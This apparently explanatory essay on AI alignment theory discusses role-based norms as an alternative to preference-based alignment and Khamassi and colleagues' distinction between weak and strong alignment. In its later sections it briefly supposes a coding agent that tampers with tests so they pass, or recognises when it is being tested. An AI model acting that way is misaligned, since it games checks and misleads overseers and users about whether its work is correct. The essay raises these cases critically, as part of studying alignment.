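*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions the assumption that alignment must rest on people's preferences. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not basic. Preferences also change over time and may conflict in different settings. A single reward can't represent them well outside narrow tasks, and adding up many people's preferences does not reliably give a good or acceptable result.

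They propose to align each system with standards suited to its social role. A narrow tool would follow criteria for its task, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. The people affected, who have different interests, would negotiate and agree on these standards. Alignment would then rest on their agreement rather than on satisfying their preferences or on their total welfare.

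Under her profession's standards, the accountant should not sign accounts she knows to be false, however pleased the client would be, and she doesn't have to calculate the effect on everyone's welfare before refusing. A coding agent could follow a similar rule against altering tests to make them pass. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may focus on caring for the whole patient and doctors on diagnosis and treatment. Standards for each role would preserve these differences, which pooling their preferences could hide.

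The most serious objection to the claim that a system needs feedback or a welfare objective is that a system could be trained only on agreed norms. Like a Go program, it would have neither signal, but its good behaviour would not be a coincidence. The claim holds only if it is broadened to say that some human judgement about how the system should behave must enter its training, whether as a rating, a measure of welfare or an agreed standard.

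Training an agent to follow norms also relies on proxies, because a developer has to turn each standard into a training signal. One method is constitutional training, in which an AI model applies written principles. The agent may then find outputs that satisfy the model's interpretation of a rule but defeat the rule's purpose. For example, a rule against altering tests doesn't cover a program that recognises when it is being tested. People also have to agree on the standards and revise them, and those with the least power may have little say.

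### Another meaning of weak alignment

Khamassi and colleagues use "weak alignment" differently, to describe a system that behaves in line with human values without understanding them. For example, a system can protect privacy by withholding listed kinds of personal data without understanding why privacy matters. Strong alignment requires a system to understand human values and be able to reason about people's intentions and represent the effects of actions.

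RLHF produces only weak alignment in this sense, because training can reward the right answers without producing such understanding. A system trained on a perfect measure of welfare could also be only weakly aligned. Khamassi and colleagues ask what the system understands, whereas the argument about verifiable rewards is about what its training objective contains.

In tests in 2023 and 2024, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all gave good answers when a question mentioned dignity explicitly, but they usually missed threats to human values in scenarios that left the issue implicit. These models are several generations old, so the results are little evidence about current ones, but the distinction between strong and weak alignment doesn't depend on these results.

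Understanding might help a system recognise harms that no rater or test has covered, but it doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Khamassi and colleagues accept that a system that meets all three of their conditions could still be misaligned if it had different priorities. For example, a coding agent could correctly represent what the tests are for and what will happen to users if the bug remains, and still tamper with the tests because its training rewarded a pass.
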